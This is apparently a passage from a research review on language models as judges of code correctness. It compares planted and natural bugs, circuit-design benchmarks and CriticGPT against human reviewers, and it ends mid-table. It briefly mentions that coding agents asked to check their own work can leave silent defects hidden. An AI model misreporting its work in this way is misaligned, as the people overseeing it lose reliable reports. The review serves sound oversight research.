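Models that reason at length before answering did much better than those that don't. Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model, beat specially trained judges up to nine times its size. Changing which program came first shifted some judges' accuracy by as much as 14 percentage points, though Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy stayed fairly steady.

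Accuracy also depended on which model wrote the code. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose correctly in 90% of the pairs written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but in only 73% of its own. Most of the other judges were also less accurate on Gemini 2.5 Pro's code. A stronger model may make subtler mistakes, or it may fail only on harder problems, and the benchmark doesn't separate these possibilities.

The judges did worse when they saw one program at a time. When Jiang and colleagues asked ten of the judges to score each solution separately from 1 to 5, the correct and buggy programs got the same score about half the time. Qwen3-14B, for example, scored the correct program higher in 45.5% of pairs, the buggy one higher in 7.6%, and both the same in the remaining 46.9%.

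More recent models do well even when judging one program at a time. For *Beyond the Verdict*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 900 C++ programs that people and models had written for 39 problems from that year's USACO contests, a US programming competition for school students. One third of the programs were correct, so rejecting everything would score 67%. Without running any code, Claude Opus 4.8 correctly judged 94.8% of programs for easier problems and 82.4% for harder ones. GPT-5.5 scored 94.4% and 90.8%.

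For each program a model rejected, Deng and colleagues also asked the model for an input that would make the program fail, then ran the program on that input. This is a much stricter test than asking only for a verdict, because general suspicion of unfamiliar code won't produce an input that breaks it. On the harder problems, Claude Opus 4.8 supplied a working counterexample for 87.6% of the wrong programs and GPT-5.5 for 92.0%, so these models clearly found real bugs by reading the code.

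False rejections remained a problem, however. Claude Opus 4.8 made about 111 errors on the 630 programs for harder problems. It rejected every program for which it supplied a counterexample, so it accepted at most about 52 of the 420 wrong programs. At least 59 of its errors must therefore have been rejections of the 210 correct programs, a false rejection rate of at least 28%. The same calculation for GPT-5.5 gives at least 12%.

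Deng and colleagues also used 1,046 faulty programs that passed a contest site's standard tests but failed on an input another user found. GPT-5.5 rejected 89.9% of these programs and found an input that broke 77.0%, while Claude Opus 4.8 rejected 75.7% and found one for 67.1%. The rejection rates are weak evidence because the set contains no correct programs, but the counterexamples show that both models could find bugs the standard tests had missed.

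Contest problems have unusually precise descriptions, and each solution fits in one file. For changes to whole projects, *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) found that coding agents judged finished work correctly only 53% of the time.

### Which kinds of bug get through?

Few studies break down their results by kind of bug, and those that do use different categories. The most convenient source for short functions is the set of buggy HumanEval solutions that Jin and Chen used, which comes from *OctoPack* (2023). One of its authors planted all 164 bugs by hand:

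| Kind of bug | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong value | 44 | a running product starts at 0 |
| Missing logic | 33 | the code leaves out a call to `abs` |
| Excess logic | 31 | the code adds 1 to the result |
| Wrong operator | 25 | the code checks whether something equals 0 when it shouldn't |
| Wrong variable | 23 | |
| Wrong function | 8 | |

Some of these bugs are obvious. For example, a running product that starts at 0 stays at 0 for ordinary numbers. This may help explain why Jin and Chen's five judges accepted only 2% to 17% of the buggy HumanEval functions when asked for a plain yes or no. The groups are also small, so one verdict on a wrong-function bug changes that group's rate by 12.5 percentage points.

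*An Empirical Evaluation of Locally Deployed LLMs for Bug Detection* (2026) provides some evidence on missing edge cases from real Python bugs. It gave two small models, LLaMA 3.2 and Mistral, one function at a time. Both did best on missing or incorrect checks for `None`, Python's empty value, but even then their accuracy was only about 60%. Crupi and colleagues' judges overlooked the same kind of missing check. The two models reached about 51% on wrong return values but only 22% and 17% on bugs that involved several interacting parts. The paper's explanation is that missing checks follow patterns the models have seen in training, whereas the cause of a complex bug may lie outside the function.

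A judge can easily miss off-by-one errors and wrong operators when the rest of the code looks right. In *DevBench* (2026), three experienced programmers and a model judge scored the same 450 code completions. The judge's score was too high in 31 of the 50 disagreements analysed. The most common reason, in 19 of those 31 cases, was plausible code with a small logical error, such as a wrong boundary, a wrong variable or operators applied in the wrong order.

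There is no clear ranking from easy to hard, though. The results for Haroon and colleagues' four planted faults vary by model and language, although finding the faulty line in a program of about 250 lines is a different task from giving a verdict on a short function:

| Planted bug | Claude Sonnet 4.5, Python | Claude Sonnet 4.5, Java | GPT-4o, Python | GPT-4o, Java |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-by-one loop | 44.8% | 83.3% | 32.7% | 16.7% |
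| Misplaced return | 58.8% | 41.7% | 23.3% | 23.3% |
| Swapped boolean operator | 31.9% | 71.1% | 20.4% | 17.3% |
| Swapped arithmetic operator | 32.9% | 31.7% | 28.1% | 27.9% |

In Java, the off-by-one loop was the easiest fault for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to detect and the hardest for GPT-4o. This result probably rests on only 24 programs, since all ten models' scores on that fault are multiples of 1/24.

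High detection rates for off-by-one bugs need the same caution as GPT-4-turbo's mutant score, because judges also report boundary errors that aren't there. Jin and Chen sorted 4,190 explanations that five judges gave for rejecting correct code. In 553 of them (13%), the main complaint was a boundary error, such as using `<` instead of `<=`. A judge that often makes this complaint will flag many real off-by-one bugs, whether or not it has worked out what the code does at the boundary.

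## Are planted bugs as hard to catch as real ones?

GPT-4-turbo caught a larger share of the mutants that Crupi and colleagues planted than of the natural bugs, which models had made while trying to write correct code. But the two groups contained different functions, so the comparison is rough. In November 2026, Mahmud ran a fairer test on code for digital circuits, in which the same judges were given a planted bug and a natural bug in the same design.

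### A test on circuit designs

Engineers write hardware description code, in languages such as Verilog, to specify a digital circuit that a factory can build. The parts of a circuit all work at the same time, unlike the lines of a Python program, and stored values usually change together on each tick of a clock.

Mahmud's benchmark, RTLReviewBench, has 114 matched pairs of modules, most of them a few dozen lines long. In 97 pairs the bug is natural, meaning that a Qwen2.5-Coder model tried to write the module and produced code that compiles but fails its tests. Zhu and Ranawat (2026) had collected these failures for *What Do RTL Repair Benchmarks Actually Measure?*, a study of circuit repair. Engineers planted the other 17 bugs by hand.

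Mahmud simulated every module and kept a pair only if the correct version passed its testbench (the hardware equivalent of a test suite) and the buggy version failed. He also removed file names and comments that hinted at the answer. Twelve judges then received the specification and one module at a time, without tools.

| Judge | Bugs missed, of 114 | Correct modules rejected, of 114 | Pair accuracy |
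|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 4 | 2 | 94.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 6 | 93.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3 | 13 | 87.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0 | 15 | 86.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 4 | 33 | 69.3% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 3 | 61 | 45.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 2 | 67 | 40.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 30 | 47 | 36.0% |

Eleven of the twelve judges missed at most 3.5% of the bugs, while false rejection rates ran from 2% to 59%. The judges rejected correct modules 325 times and missed bugs 59 times. Llama 3.3 70B made 30 of the 59 misses. Without it, false rejections outnumber missed bugs by almost ten to one.

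Mahmud traced the false rejections mainly to misapplied language rules, requirements that the specification doesn't contain, and objections to legal but newer syntax. Gemini 3.8 Flash, for example, claimed that a shift would lose its upper bits because the number being shifted was four bits wide. Verilog widens the number to fit its eight-bit destination, so no bits are lost. All twelve judges rejected one module that was labeled correct but contradicts its specification in a case that the testbench doesn't catch. Twelve of the 325 false rejections therefore come from an error in the benchmark.

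### A natural bug and a mutant in the same design

Zhu and Ranawat had also used fixed rules to make mutants of correct circuit modules. Mahmud had a correct module, a natural bug and a mutant for each of 42 designs. Each of the twelve judges gave a verdict on all 42 natural bugs and all 42 mutants, for a total of 504 verdicts on each kind. They also judged the correct modules twice, once with each set.

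| | With natural bugs | With mutants |
|---|---|---|
| Buggy modules accepted | 28 of 504 (5.6%) | 9 of 504 (1.8%) |
| Correct modules rejected | 111 of 504 (22.0%) | 104 of 504 (20.6%) |

The judges missed natural bugs about three times as often as planted ones (mutants). A benchmark made only of these mutants would have understated how often the judges miss natural bugs, but its false-alarm results would have been nearly the same.

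Mahmud suggests that a mutant changes a single visible symbol, whereas a natural bug sits in code that a model generated to look right. For example, one specification asked for an XNOR gate, which outputs 1 when its two inputs are equal, and the model wrote `~a ^ ~b`. This code has the exclusive-or and the negation that a reader expects in an XNOR, but the two negations cancel out, so the module outputs 1 when the inputs differ.

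The kinds of mutant that judges missed offer some support for this explanation. On a larger set of 50 mutants, the judges missed 10 times in 600 verdicts. Six of those misses were on mutants that swap the two branches of a conditional, which moves symbols around without adding or removing any. Judges accepted 5% of these mutants, close to the rate for natural bugs, and under 1% of all others. But this evidence is only six verdicts on ten modules.

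Memorization could also explain the gap. The correct modules come from a public benchmark, and Mahmud warns that they may be in the judges' training data. If so, a mutant is code the judge has seen with one part changed, while the natural bug is in code that is new to it. The judges would lose that advantage on a company's private code.

The counts are too small for a firm conclusion. Llama accounts for 9 of the 28 missed natural bugs and 4 of the 9 missed mutants. Ten of the twelve judges missed fewer mutants than natural bugs, but for each of them except Llama the difference was only one to three verdicts. A judge's verdicts can vary that much on the same code. For example, o4-mini rejected 6 of the 42 correct modules in one round and 3 in the other. No single judge's change in accuracy was statistically significant after Mahmud corrected for the number of comparisons.

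The pooled difference is significant (p < 0.001), but the test treats the 504 pairs of verdicts as independent. The twelve judges all saw the same 42 natural bugs, so a few that were unusually hard to spot could have caused most of the misses. Natural bugs were probably harder for these judges, but the three-to-one ratio is only a rough estimate. It also comes from small circuit modules, with natural bugs from one family of code-writing models.

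### Six bugs that were not bugs

Mahmud's benchmark originally had 120 pairs. He removed six after finding that the "buggy" module in each did the same thing as the correct one and failed only because of how the simulator handles time.

Three of these modules contained an explicit delay, which tells the simulator to wait before it updates an output. Their logic matched the reference, but the test clock switched every 5 picoseconds, so the outputs arrived late. The other three differed from the reference only at the start of the simulation. One copied its input to its output, and failed 2 of 100 checks because the simulator didn't trigger the copy at time zero. All twelve judges called this module correct. For the remaining two, the reference set its output to 0 before the first clock tick, which the specification did not require.

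The judges accepted the six modules in 59 of 72 verdicts. Each acceptance counted as a missed bug under the original labels, which doubled the total from 59 to 118.

The mislabelled modules had also made judges look worse than they were at catching bugs from a code-writing model that had received extra training. Ten of the original bugs came from this model, and most judges seemed to miss 30% to 50% of them. Three of the ten were the modules with delays, so a judge that rightly accepted all three would appear to miss 30%. Once Mahmud removed them, nine of the twelve judges caught all of the other seven.

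Mahmud did this check after the judges had answered, which could have tempted him to excuse their mistakes. But he gives a specific, verifiable reason for each removal. Some errors may remain because he did not use formal equivalence checking, which tries to prove that two circuits always behave alike.

Zhu and Ranawat show that including the first clock cycle of a simulation can reverse a result. They had GPT-5.5 repair 79 mutants, once with only a diagnostic message from a software tool and once with the specification as well. When they compared outputs from the first cycle onward, 75.9% of the repairs passed without the specification and 64.6% passed with it, so the specification appeared to do harm. When they skipped that cycle, 91.1% passed without the specification and 98.7% passed with it. Formal checking gave 89.9% and 98.7%.

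### Giving the reason before the verdict

Mahmud's standard prompt asked for the verdict first and a short reason afterwards. A language model writes its answer in order, so a reason given after the verdict can't influence it. In 15 answers, the judge gave a verdict and then reached the opposite one in its explanation. For example, Gemma 4 31B called the faulty XNOR module correct, then worked out that the code computes XOR and concluded that it was buggy.

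Mahmud then changed two things in the prompt. He moved the reason ahead of the verdict, and he told the judge to trace the signals and timing step by step. To separate the two effects, he tested every combination on the three judges that had gained the most from both changes together. The table gives the share of all modules that each judged correctly:

| Order of the answer | Told to trace the logic? | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 mini | Gemma 4 31B |
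|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict, then reason | no | 69.7% | 71.9% | 78.9% |
| Verdict, then reason | yes | 67.1% | 68.9% | 80.7% |
| Reason, then verdict | no | 77.6% | 81.6% | 85.1% |
| Reason, then verdict | yes | 86.0% | 83.8% | 90.4% |

Changing the order alone raised accuracy by about 8 percentage points on average. The tracing instruction alone about tripled the length of the answers and lowered accuracy by about 1 point. Together, the two changes added 13 points. Tracing therefore helped only when it came before the verdict, and even then it added little for GPT-4.1 mini.

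Some of the improvement came from greater leniency. With both changes, GPT-4.1 rejected 22 correct modules, down from 67, but missed 10 bugs, up from 2. GPT-4.1 mini missed 16 bugs, up from 3, while Gemma 4 31B missed 4 either way. But all three got better at telling correct modules from buggy ones, since pair accuracy rose from 40.4% to 73.7% for GPT-4.1 and by about 25 points for the other two. A team that fears missed bugs more than false alarms might still prefer GPT-4.1 without the changes.

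Not every judge improved. Models that already reason at length before answering changed little, presumably because the order of the written answer makes less difference for them. Llama's accuracy barely changed, but the share of bugs it missed rose from 26% to 36%.

Asking the same judge repeatedly did not improve accuracy. Mahmud took five answers from each of three judges, with some randomness in the wording, and used the majority verdict. Accuracy stayed the same for Gemini 3.8 Flash and fell slightly for Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 was wrong all five times on 28 of the 228 modules, so a majority vote could not correct those errors.

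Different models make more varied mistakes. Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed on 219 modules and were right about 217 of them. An engineer could then simulate only the nine modules where the models disagreed.

### Catching a bug for the wrong reason

Mahmud's audit of explanations also shows how much accidental catches inflated each judge's score. GPT-4.1 flagged 98.2% of the buggy modules but named the real defect in only 90.4%. In nine cases it described a defect that didn't exist. Both figures were 99.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

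Both models that performed the audit rated explanations from their own company's models more favourably, in one case by up to 9 percentage points. A human check confirmed that 48 of the 50 explanations the auditors had marked as false were false.

The audit covered the 114 main pairs but not the separate set of mutants. Some of the judges' successes on mutants may therefore also have been accidents, and the true gap between mutants and natural bugs could be larger or smaller than the gap measured from the verdicts.

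### Mutants and real faults in software testing

Researchers in ordinary software testing have argued for much longer about whether a test suite that kills more mutants also catches more real faults. Andrews, Briand and Labiche (2005) concluded that it generally does, because mutants made by rules resemble real faults. They also found that bugs planted by hand seem harder to detect than real ones, so results for one type of planted bug may not apply to the other. Mahmud's judges likewise did worse on the designs with hand-planted bugs, although those designs were also longer.

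Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014), in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, studied 357 faults that developers had fixed in five Java programs. For each fault they compared a test suite with and without a test that exposes it. If mutants represent the fault well, adding that test should also kill mutants that had survived before. This happened for 73% of the faults. Better or additional mutation rules could cover another 10%, including this one from a mathematics library:

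```java
FastMath.pow(2 * FastMath.PI, -dim / 2)     // buggy
FastMath.pow(2 * FastMath.PI, -0.5 * dim)   // fixed
```

Here `dim` is a whole number, so Java drops the fraction when it divides. When `dim` is 3, the buggy line uses an exponent of -1 instead of -1.5.

No obvious rule could produce a suitable mutant for the remaining 17%. In more than half of these, the programmer had chosen a wrong algorithm, and the fix was to change or rewrite it. A benchmark of one-symbol mutants doesn't include bugs of this kind.

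Just and colleagues also found that test suites that killed more mutants tended to detect more real faults. Papadakis, Shin and colleagues (2018), in *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?*, objected that larger suites kill more mutants and detect more faults because they contain more tests. When they compared suites of the same size, drawn at random from a large pool, the correlation became weak. Fewer than 1% of the mutants behaved like the real faults. Even so, the suites that killed the most mutants were significantly better at finding faults than random suites of the same size.

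*Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size* (Chen, Gopinath and colleagues, 2020), a reply that Just co-wrote, argues that researchers should not hold size fixed in this way. It says that randomly drawn test suites of a set size are unrealistic, because suites normally grow as developers add tests to cover more behaviour.

Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026) partly support both sides in *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?* They had 11 models write over 100,000 tests for 318 Java methods with known faults. When the tests were written from the correct code, models whose tests caught more mutants (planted bugs) also caught more real faults, with a correlation of up to 0.86. Among test suites from a single model, the correlation was weak. The size of the test suite made little difference.

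Mutants may similarly be good enough to rank judges, even if they don't give a realistic miss rate. In Mahmud's data, Llama was the worst judge on both kinds of bug, but the other judges missed too few bugs to be ranked, so the data can't settle this.

### Similar to a test, different to a reader

Even a mutant that represents a real fault perfectly for testing purposes can be much easier to see. *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation* (2026) measures how close a mutant is to a real bug with the Ochiai coefficient, which compares the tests that each one fails:

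- **Similarity** = tests that both fail ÷ √(tests the mutant fails × tests the real bug fails)

If the mutant fails 4 tests, the real bug fails 9, and 3 of those tests fail in both cases, the similarity is 3 ÷ √(4 × 9) = 0.5. It reaches 1 when both fail exactly the same tests.

The function from earlier that counts the numbers between two limits shows what this measure leaves out. Its mutant tests `lo <= x < hi` where it should test `lo <= x <= hi`. Here is another buggy version, which uses binary search:

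```python
def wrong_search(xs, lo, hi):
    s = sorted(xs)
    return bisect_left(s, hi) - bisect_left(s, lo)
```

The mutant and `wrong_search` both leave out numbers equal to `hi`. They return the same result on every permitted input, so their similarity is 1 on any test suite that exposes the bug. A judge can find the mutant's error by comparing `<` with the word "inclusive" in the specification. To find the error in `wrong_search`, the judge has to know that `bisect_left` counts only the entries below `hi`, while `bisect_right` also counts those equal to it. Evidence that mutants are good substitutes for real faults in testing therefore doesn't show that they are good substitutes when a model reads the code.

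### Planted bugs as a challenge for models

Research on earlier bug detectors suggests that good results on planted bugs may not carry over to real ones. *On Distribution Shift in Learning-based Bug Detectors* (2022) reports that neural networks trained and tested on planted bugs often scored above 90% accuracy. On real projects, fewer than 10% of their warnings were right. The paper attributes the poor results to differences between planted and real bugs.

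A similar drop could occur simply because real bugs are rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 functions are buggy, and a detector correctly classifies 90% of the buggy functions and 90% of the correct ones. It flags 9 buggy functions and 99 correct ones, so only about 8% of its warnings are right, even if the real bugs are no harder to spot than the planted ones.

Newer studies mostly measure whether models can repair bugs. Sonwane, White and colleagues (2025), in *BugPilot*, used Claude Sonnet 4 to make bugs in two ways. In one, they told it to plant a bug. In the other, they asked it to add a feature and kept the result if it accidentally broke an existing test. They then had models try to fix these bugs and others from existing collections:

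| Origin of the bugs | Fixed by Claude Sonnet 4 | Fixed by GPT-5 | Fixed by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undoing changes that people had made to projects | 63.5% | 68.7% | 32.8% |
| Planted by rules or by models rewriting code | 65.9% | 77.5% | 29.4% |
| Planted on purpose by Claude Sonnet 4 | 54.6% | 67.8% | 13.4% |
| Made by accident while adding a feature | 41.4% | 53.4% | 18.5% |

Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 fixed a smaller share of the accidental bugs than of the deliberate ones, while GPT-4o fixed a larger share. The accidental bugs involved much larger changes, averaging 4,376 tokens (short pieces of text) across about four files, compared with 435 tokens in one or two files for the deliberate bugs. Size alone might explain the difference in fix rates. Claude Sonnet 4 also fixed 70.8% of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified (a collection of real problems reported by users), a higher share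 than for any group in the table. The results therefore don't show that natural bugs are generally harder to fix.

Planted bugs can also be harder than real ones. *SWE-at-Scale* (2026) describes a method that learns to reverse real bug fixes, creating new bugs that resemble developers' mistakes. Every model tested repaired fewer of these bugs than of the problems in SWE-bench Verified.

Repair differs from judging because the model receives a description of the problem and knows that a bug exists. OpenAI's tests of CriticGPT, which used both planted and natural bugs, are closer to code review. A planted bug that passes the existing tests isn't necessarily hard to spot by reading the code. Kiele and colleagues had models write mutants designed to pass tests, but these might still be obvious to a judge that compares the code with its specification.

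## Do model critics find more planted bugs than human reviewers?

In OpenAI's tests of CriticGPT, model critics caught many more planted bugs than the people OpenAI paid to review code (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*). CriticGPT was a GPT-4 model trained to write critiques to help the contractors who rate ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI trains its models on those ratings, so training can reward a mistake that a contractor overlooks.

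### How CriticGPT learned from planted bugs

Contractors started with code that ChatGPT had written for a user, mostly in Python, and edited it to add a subtle bug. One example in the paper is a function that should return n separate empty lists:

```python
def n_lists(n):                      # ChatGPT's version
    return [[] for _ in range(n)]

def n_lists(n):                      # with the planted bug
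    return [[]] * n
```

For n = 3, both versions return a list that prints as `[[], [], []]`. But in the second version, all three entries are the same list, so adding an item to one adds it to the others.

The contractor then described the bug as if they had found it during a code review. They also had a critic read the altered code three times, and if it caught the bug every time, they were supposed to make the bug trickier. OpenAI didn't enforce this strictly, but the bugs still became noticeably harder for both critics and the research team to find.

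Next, the same contractor compared three model-written critiques with their own description of the bug. They rated each one from 1 to 7 on several questions, including whether it mentioned the planted bug, whether it missed another severe problem and whether it contained a nitpick or a fake problem. They also gave an overall rating. OpenAI trained a second model, called a reward model, to predict the overall ratings, and used its predictions as the reward when training CriticGPT with reinforcement learning.

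Planting the bugs made the ratings of critiques more reliable. Contractors could easily check whether a critique mentioned a particular bug, but had difficulty telling whether a critique of unfamiliar code had missed something. They agreed with one another more often on whether a critique mentioned the particular bug than on whether it was comprehensive or had invented a problem. Critics trained only on unaltered code did much worse on both planted and natural bugs.

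### What the critics and the contractors caught

In the final tests, raters compared four critiques of the same program without knowing who or what had written them. They could see a description of the known bug, and nobody rated their own critique. Some programs had planted bugs that OpenAI had kept out of the training data. Others were ChatGPT answers with natural bugs, which an earlier contractor had rated poorly because of a clear error.

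CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught many more of the planted bugs than the contractors did. The paper charts the three shares without giving exact figures, but a related plot shows that all the tested versions of ChatGPT and CriticGPT caught between 60% and 90%. Raters preferred model critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time. McAleese and colleagues estimate that ChatGPT would have needed about 30 times as much pre-training computation to match CriticGPT without the special training.

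The lead was smaller on natural bugs:

| Comparison on natural bugs | How often raters preferred the first |
|---|---|
| CriticGPT against contractors | 62.8% |
| Contractors helped by CriticGPT against contractors alone | 60.4% |
| CriticGPT against ChatGPT | 62.7% |

These are preferences, so they also reflect how concise and useful a critique seemed. A critique can win without catching more bugs.

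Neither set of bugs gives a neutral comparison. Someone had already caught every natural bug in the test, so that set excludes bugs that people overlook. The planted bugs resembled those CriticGPT had trained on, and the paper reports that the model learned not to point out kinds of error that were rare in that training. But contractors had chosen planted bugs that a critic sometimes missed, and no one similarly selected them to be hard for people. The models' lead on planted bugs therefore can't be explained by the set being easy for models, though it may not carry over to ordinary mistakes.

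### Finding more and inventing more

The model critics invented problems and raised nitpicks much more often than the contractors did. CriticGPT did this less than ChatGPT, but McAleese and colleagues still describe its rate as quite high. They also found that critiques with more claims were more likely to mention the known bug, and that models that invented more problems tended to catch more real ones.

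CriticGPT used a search method to control this trade-off. The method forces the model to quote a passage of the code and comment on it, and generates four possible continuations. It keeps the two that the reward model scores highest and extends each of them in four new ways. After four rounds there are 28 candidate critiques, and the method picks the one with the highest total:

- **Total** = reward model's score + (bonus × number of quoted passages)

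Suppose the reward model gives 1.0 to a critique with two comments and 0.4 to one with five. With a bonus of 0.1 per comment, the totals are 1.2 and 0.9, so the short critique scores higher. With a bonus of 0.3, they are 1.6 and 1.9, and the long one scores higher. A larger bonus produces critiques that list more real problems and more false ones. The team tried four settings, which gave averages of two to five comments, and used four comments for most results. They did not know which setting would be best for training.

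Without the search, CriticGPT was more cautious. It made fewer false claims than ChatGPT, but its critiques of natural bugs could be less comprehensive.

Every program in these tests had a known bug, so the tests can't show how often critics reject correct code. The nearest evidence comes from ChatGPT answers, mostly not code, that a contractor had rated "flawless". When CriticGPT reported a problem in one of these answers, people who checked its critique found a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially in 24% of cases. When a second contractor rated such answers without a critique, 6% got a similarly poor rating. CriticGPT's warnings were clearly informative, but about three in four did not lead to a much lower rating.

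Current models show the same trade-off. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research with enforced provenance* (2026) describes a system in which one model reviews scientific code written by others. Eight models reviewed 47 changes with planted defects and 69 without. They caught between 31 and 46 of the defects and wrongly rejected between 0 and 40 of the clean changes. GPT-5.6 Sol caught the most defects (98%) but also rejected the most clean changes (58%).

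In 295 of the 308 rejections of defective changes, the reviewer named the actual defect. In all 113 false rejections by the three GPT models, the reviewer judged the accompanying tests inadequate, and in some it also objected to the code.

### Who the human reviewers were

The contractors came from the group that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each critique. They could run the code, consult manuals and decline tasks, though they declined only 4%. These conditions were reasonable and gave the contractors more to work with than CriticGPT, which only read the code.

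McAleese and colleagues attribute the contractors' lower scores mainly to their making fewer comments when working alone. The contractors also sometimes lacked knowledge of a particular library, and some of the bugs were hard. The difference in comment counts makes the comparison less favourable to the models than it looks. If a reviewer reports only what seems worth reporting and a critic reports four things every time, the critic will catch more bugs even if both understand the code equally well. A fairer test would compare them at the same rate of false claims.

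The contractors were also unfamiliar with the code, whereas a developer who maintains a project knows what it is for and what has broken before. The paper says some people could surely outperform the models, so its result applies to experienced contractors and doesn't show how specialists would do.

In *Comparing the Effectiveness of Software Testing Strategies*, Basili and Selby (1987) had 32 professional programmers and 42 advanced students look for faults in small programs by reading or testing them. The professionals found more faults by reading the code, working out what each part did and building up to the whole, than with either of two testing methods. The students showed no such advantage for reading. The human standard for comparison therefore depends on who reads the code and how.

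Models can lack background knowledge too. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) planted one bug in each of a few short Python functions. Claude caught all five textbook boundary errors, such as a mistake in the rule for leap years. On bugs that depended on knowledge of a particular field, detection ranged from 0% to 100%. The hardest ones broke a convention that neither the code nor its description mentioned, so a specialist who knew the convention would have had an advantage. Each experiment used only five functions, so the percentages mean little.

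### Newer evidence on people

Recent work offers no clean new comparison of people and current models on planted bugs. Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026), in *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases*, had 447 Microsoft engineers review four pieces of code in late 2025, three of which contained a total of eight planted bugs. The study measured ratings and numbers of comments, and was not designed to count how many bugs people found. Some engineers left no comments even on buggy code, and the researchers later made at least one comment compulsory. A human detection rate from an experiment like this would therefore partly measure effort. The same code also got lower ratings for quality and security when its label named a junior author.

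Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, give rates for both people and agents, using natural bugs from real projects. They report that people caught 50% of the bugs, the best agent caught 71.9%, and together they would catch 82.1%. But the human figure comes from how the team built the benchmark. Half the bugs are ones that reviewers caught before the code was merged into the project, and half are ones that people found only afterwards. People therefore score 100% on the first half and 0% on the second, whatever their skill. The combined figure is the first half plus the 64.2% of the second half that the agent caught.

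The bugs in that second half got past a real review, so the agent's result on them still shows that a current model can catch many bugs that people missed. It doesn't show whether the model or human reviewers would do better on a fresh sample.

### Do people review better with a model's help?

McAleese and colleagues also gave contractors a critique from CriticGPT to edit. The contractors often kept or deleted its comments, and less often added new ones. The edited critiques were much more comprehensive than those of contractors working alone, but no more comprehensive than CriticGPT's own. They contained fewer invented problems than CriticGPT's, so the contractors mainly removed false claims and found little that the critic had missed. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) adds that trainers sometimes made rating mistakes after seeing an invented problem.

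In another experiment, on harder code, contractors had 20 minutes to decide which of two solutions to a programming-contest problem was correct, without running either. Critiques from an early version of the critic made no significant difference. ChatGPT had needed many attempts to produce a correct solution to such hard problems, and a single critique was too weak to identify the errors in the failed attempts. Deng and colleagues' results on contest problems suggest that 2026 models could do much better, but that study tested the models without people.

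OpenAI said in 2024 that it was starting to use critics like CriticGPT in its rating work. In 2025, Trębacz and colleagues wrote that CriticGPT was designed for simpler tasks and was not suitable for practical deployment. CriticGPT could not search a project's other files, and it was tested on short programs.

The most detailed experiment on ordinary code review was less encouraging. For *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues recruited 29 developers with an average of 11 years' programming experience. The researchers planted 48 issues in six small programs, each written in both Java and Python. Only about 14 of the issues made the code behave wrongly, and the rest were problems such as duplicated code or misleading documentation.

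The developers completed 72 reviews, 24 in each of three conditions. In one they worked alone, and in another they started from a GPT-4 review. In the third, they received a review that listed every planted issue, and the researchers told them that software had generated it.

| | Working alone | With GPT-4's review |
|---|---|---|
| Planted issues found (median) | 50% | 50% |
| Issues reported per review (average) | 7.7 | 11.8 |
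| Sentences per review (average) | 16.3 | 27.8 |
| Different lines commented on, all reviews | 484 | 371 |

GPT-4's reviews listed 42% of the planted issues on average, and developers who started from one added very few of their own. They concentrated on the lines GPT-4 had pointed out, keeping 89% of its suggestions on average, and overlooked serious bugs elsewhere. In one program, GPT-4 had missed that a conversion to hexadecimal (base 16) used base 8. If developers and GPT-4 had missed issues independently, a developer who finds 50% and a model that finds 42% would together find about 71%.

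The extra issues GPT-4 raised were mostly minor. Two outside developers rated severity from 1 to 3, and their ratings averaged 1.6 for these issues and 2.2 for the planted ones. The two developers often differed by a point, so these averages are rough. The developers in the experiment saved no time with a model's review, even the complete one, because they still had to check each comment against the code. They were also no more confident in their conclusions.

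The experiment was too small to rule out a useful effect on detection. The estimated effect of GPT-4's review was almost zero, but the published margin of error allows for anything from half to double the odds of finding a given issue. GPT-4 is also far weaker than current model reviewers. Developers given the complete review usually reported every planted issue, so better reviews should raise detection if people still accept most of what they are given. The final result would then depend heavily on the model, including on what it misses.

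Newer models have not removed the problem. In a 2026 survey by Newman and colleagues, 54% of developers said that AI review comments were incomplete at least half the time, and 53% complained that comments were too long or complex. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studied people supervising coding agents whose work contained defects that produced no error message. Rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work could leave such a defect hidden, and some people failed to fix one even after seeing evidence of it.

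Tufano and colleagues suggest showing the model's review only after the human reviewer has finished their own. The reviewer would search the whole program before seeing where the model had looked, and could still add anything the model had found. Their experiment did not test this order, which would take at least as much of the reviewer's time as working alone.

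## Why does code that looks right pass review?

Judges accept faulty code for several reasons, some better supported than others. Experiments show that comments and variable names change verdicts, and that harmless edits can make a model miss a bug it had just found. The evidence is weaker for the popular explanation that faulty code looks likely to a language model when it reads fluently. This fits some observations, but the studies behind it did not compare likelihood with judges' verdicts. The evidence that judges repeat the code author's misreading is of intermediate strength.

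### Comments, names and padding

In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025) used beginner-level contest problems, 200 in each of five languages (C++, Python, Java, JavaScript and Go). For each problem, they took one correct program and one that gave wrong answers, both written by human programmers, and removed all comments. They then made six changes that don't affect what a program does. Six judges saw the problem and one program at a time, and reasoned step by step before answering.

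The table shows how often two of the judges accepted the Java programs. The "wrong" columns are false acceptance rates.

| Change to the program | GPT-4o, wrong | GPT-4o, correct | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrong | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
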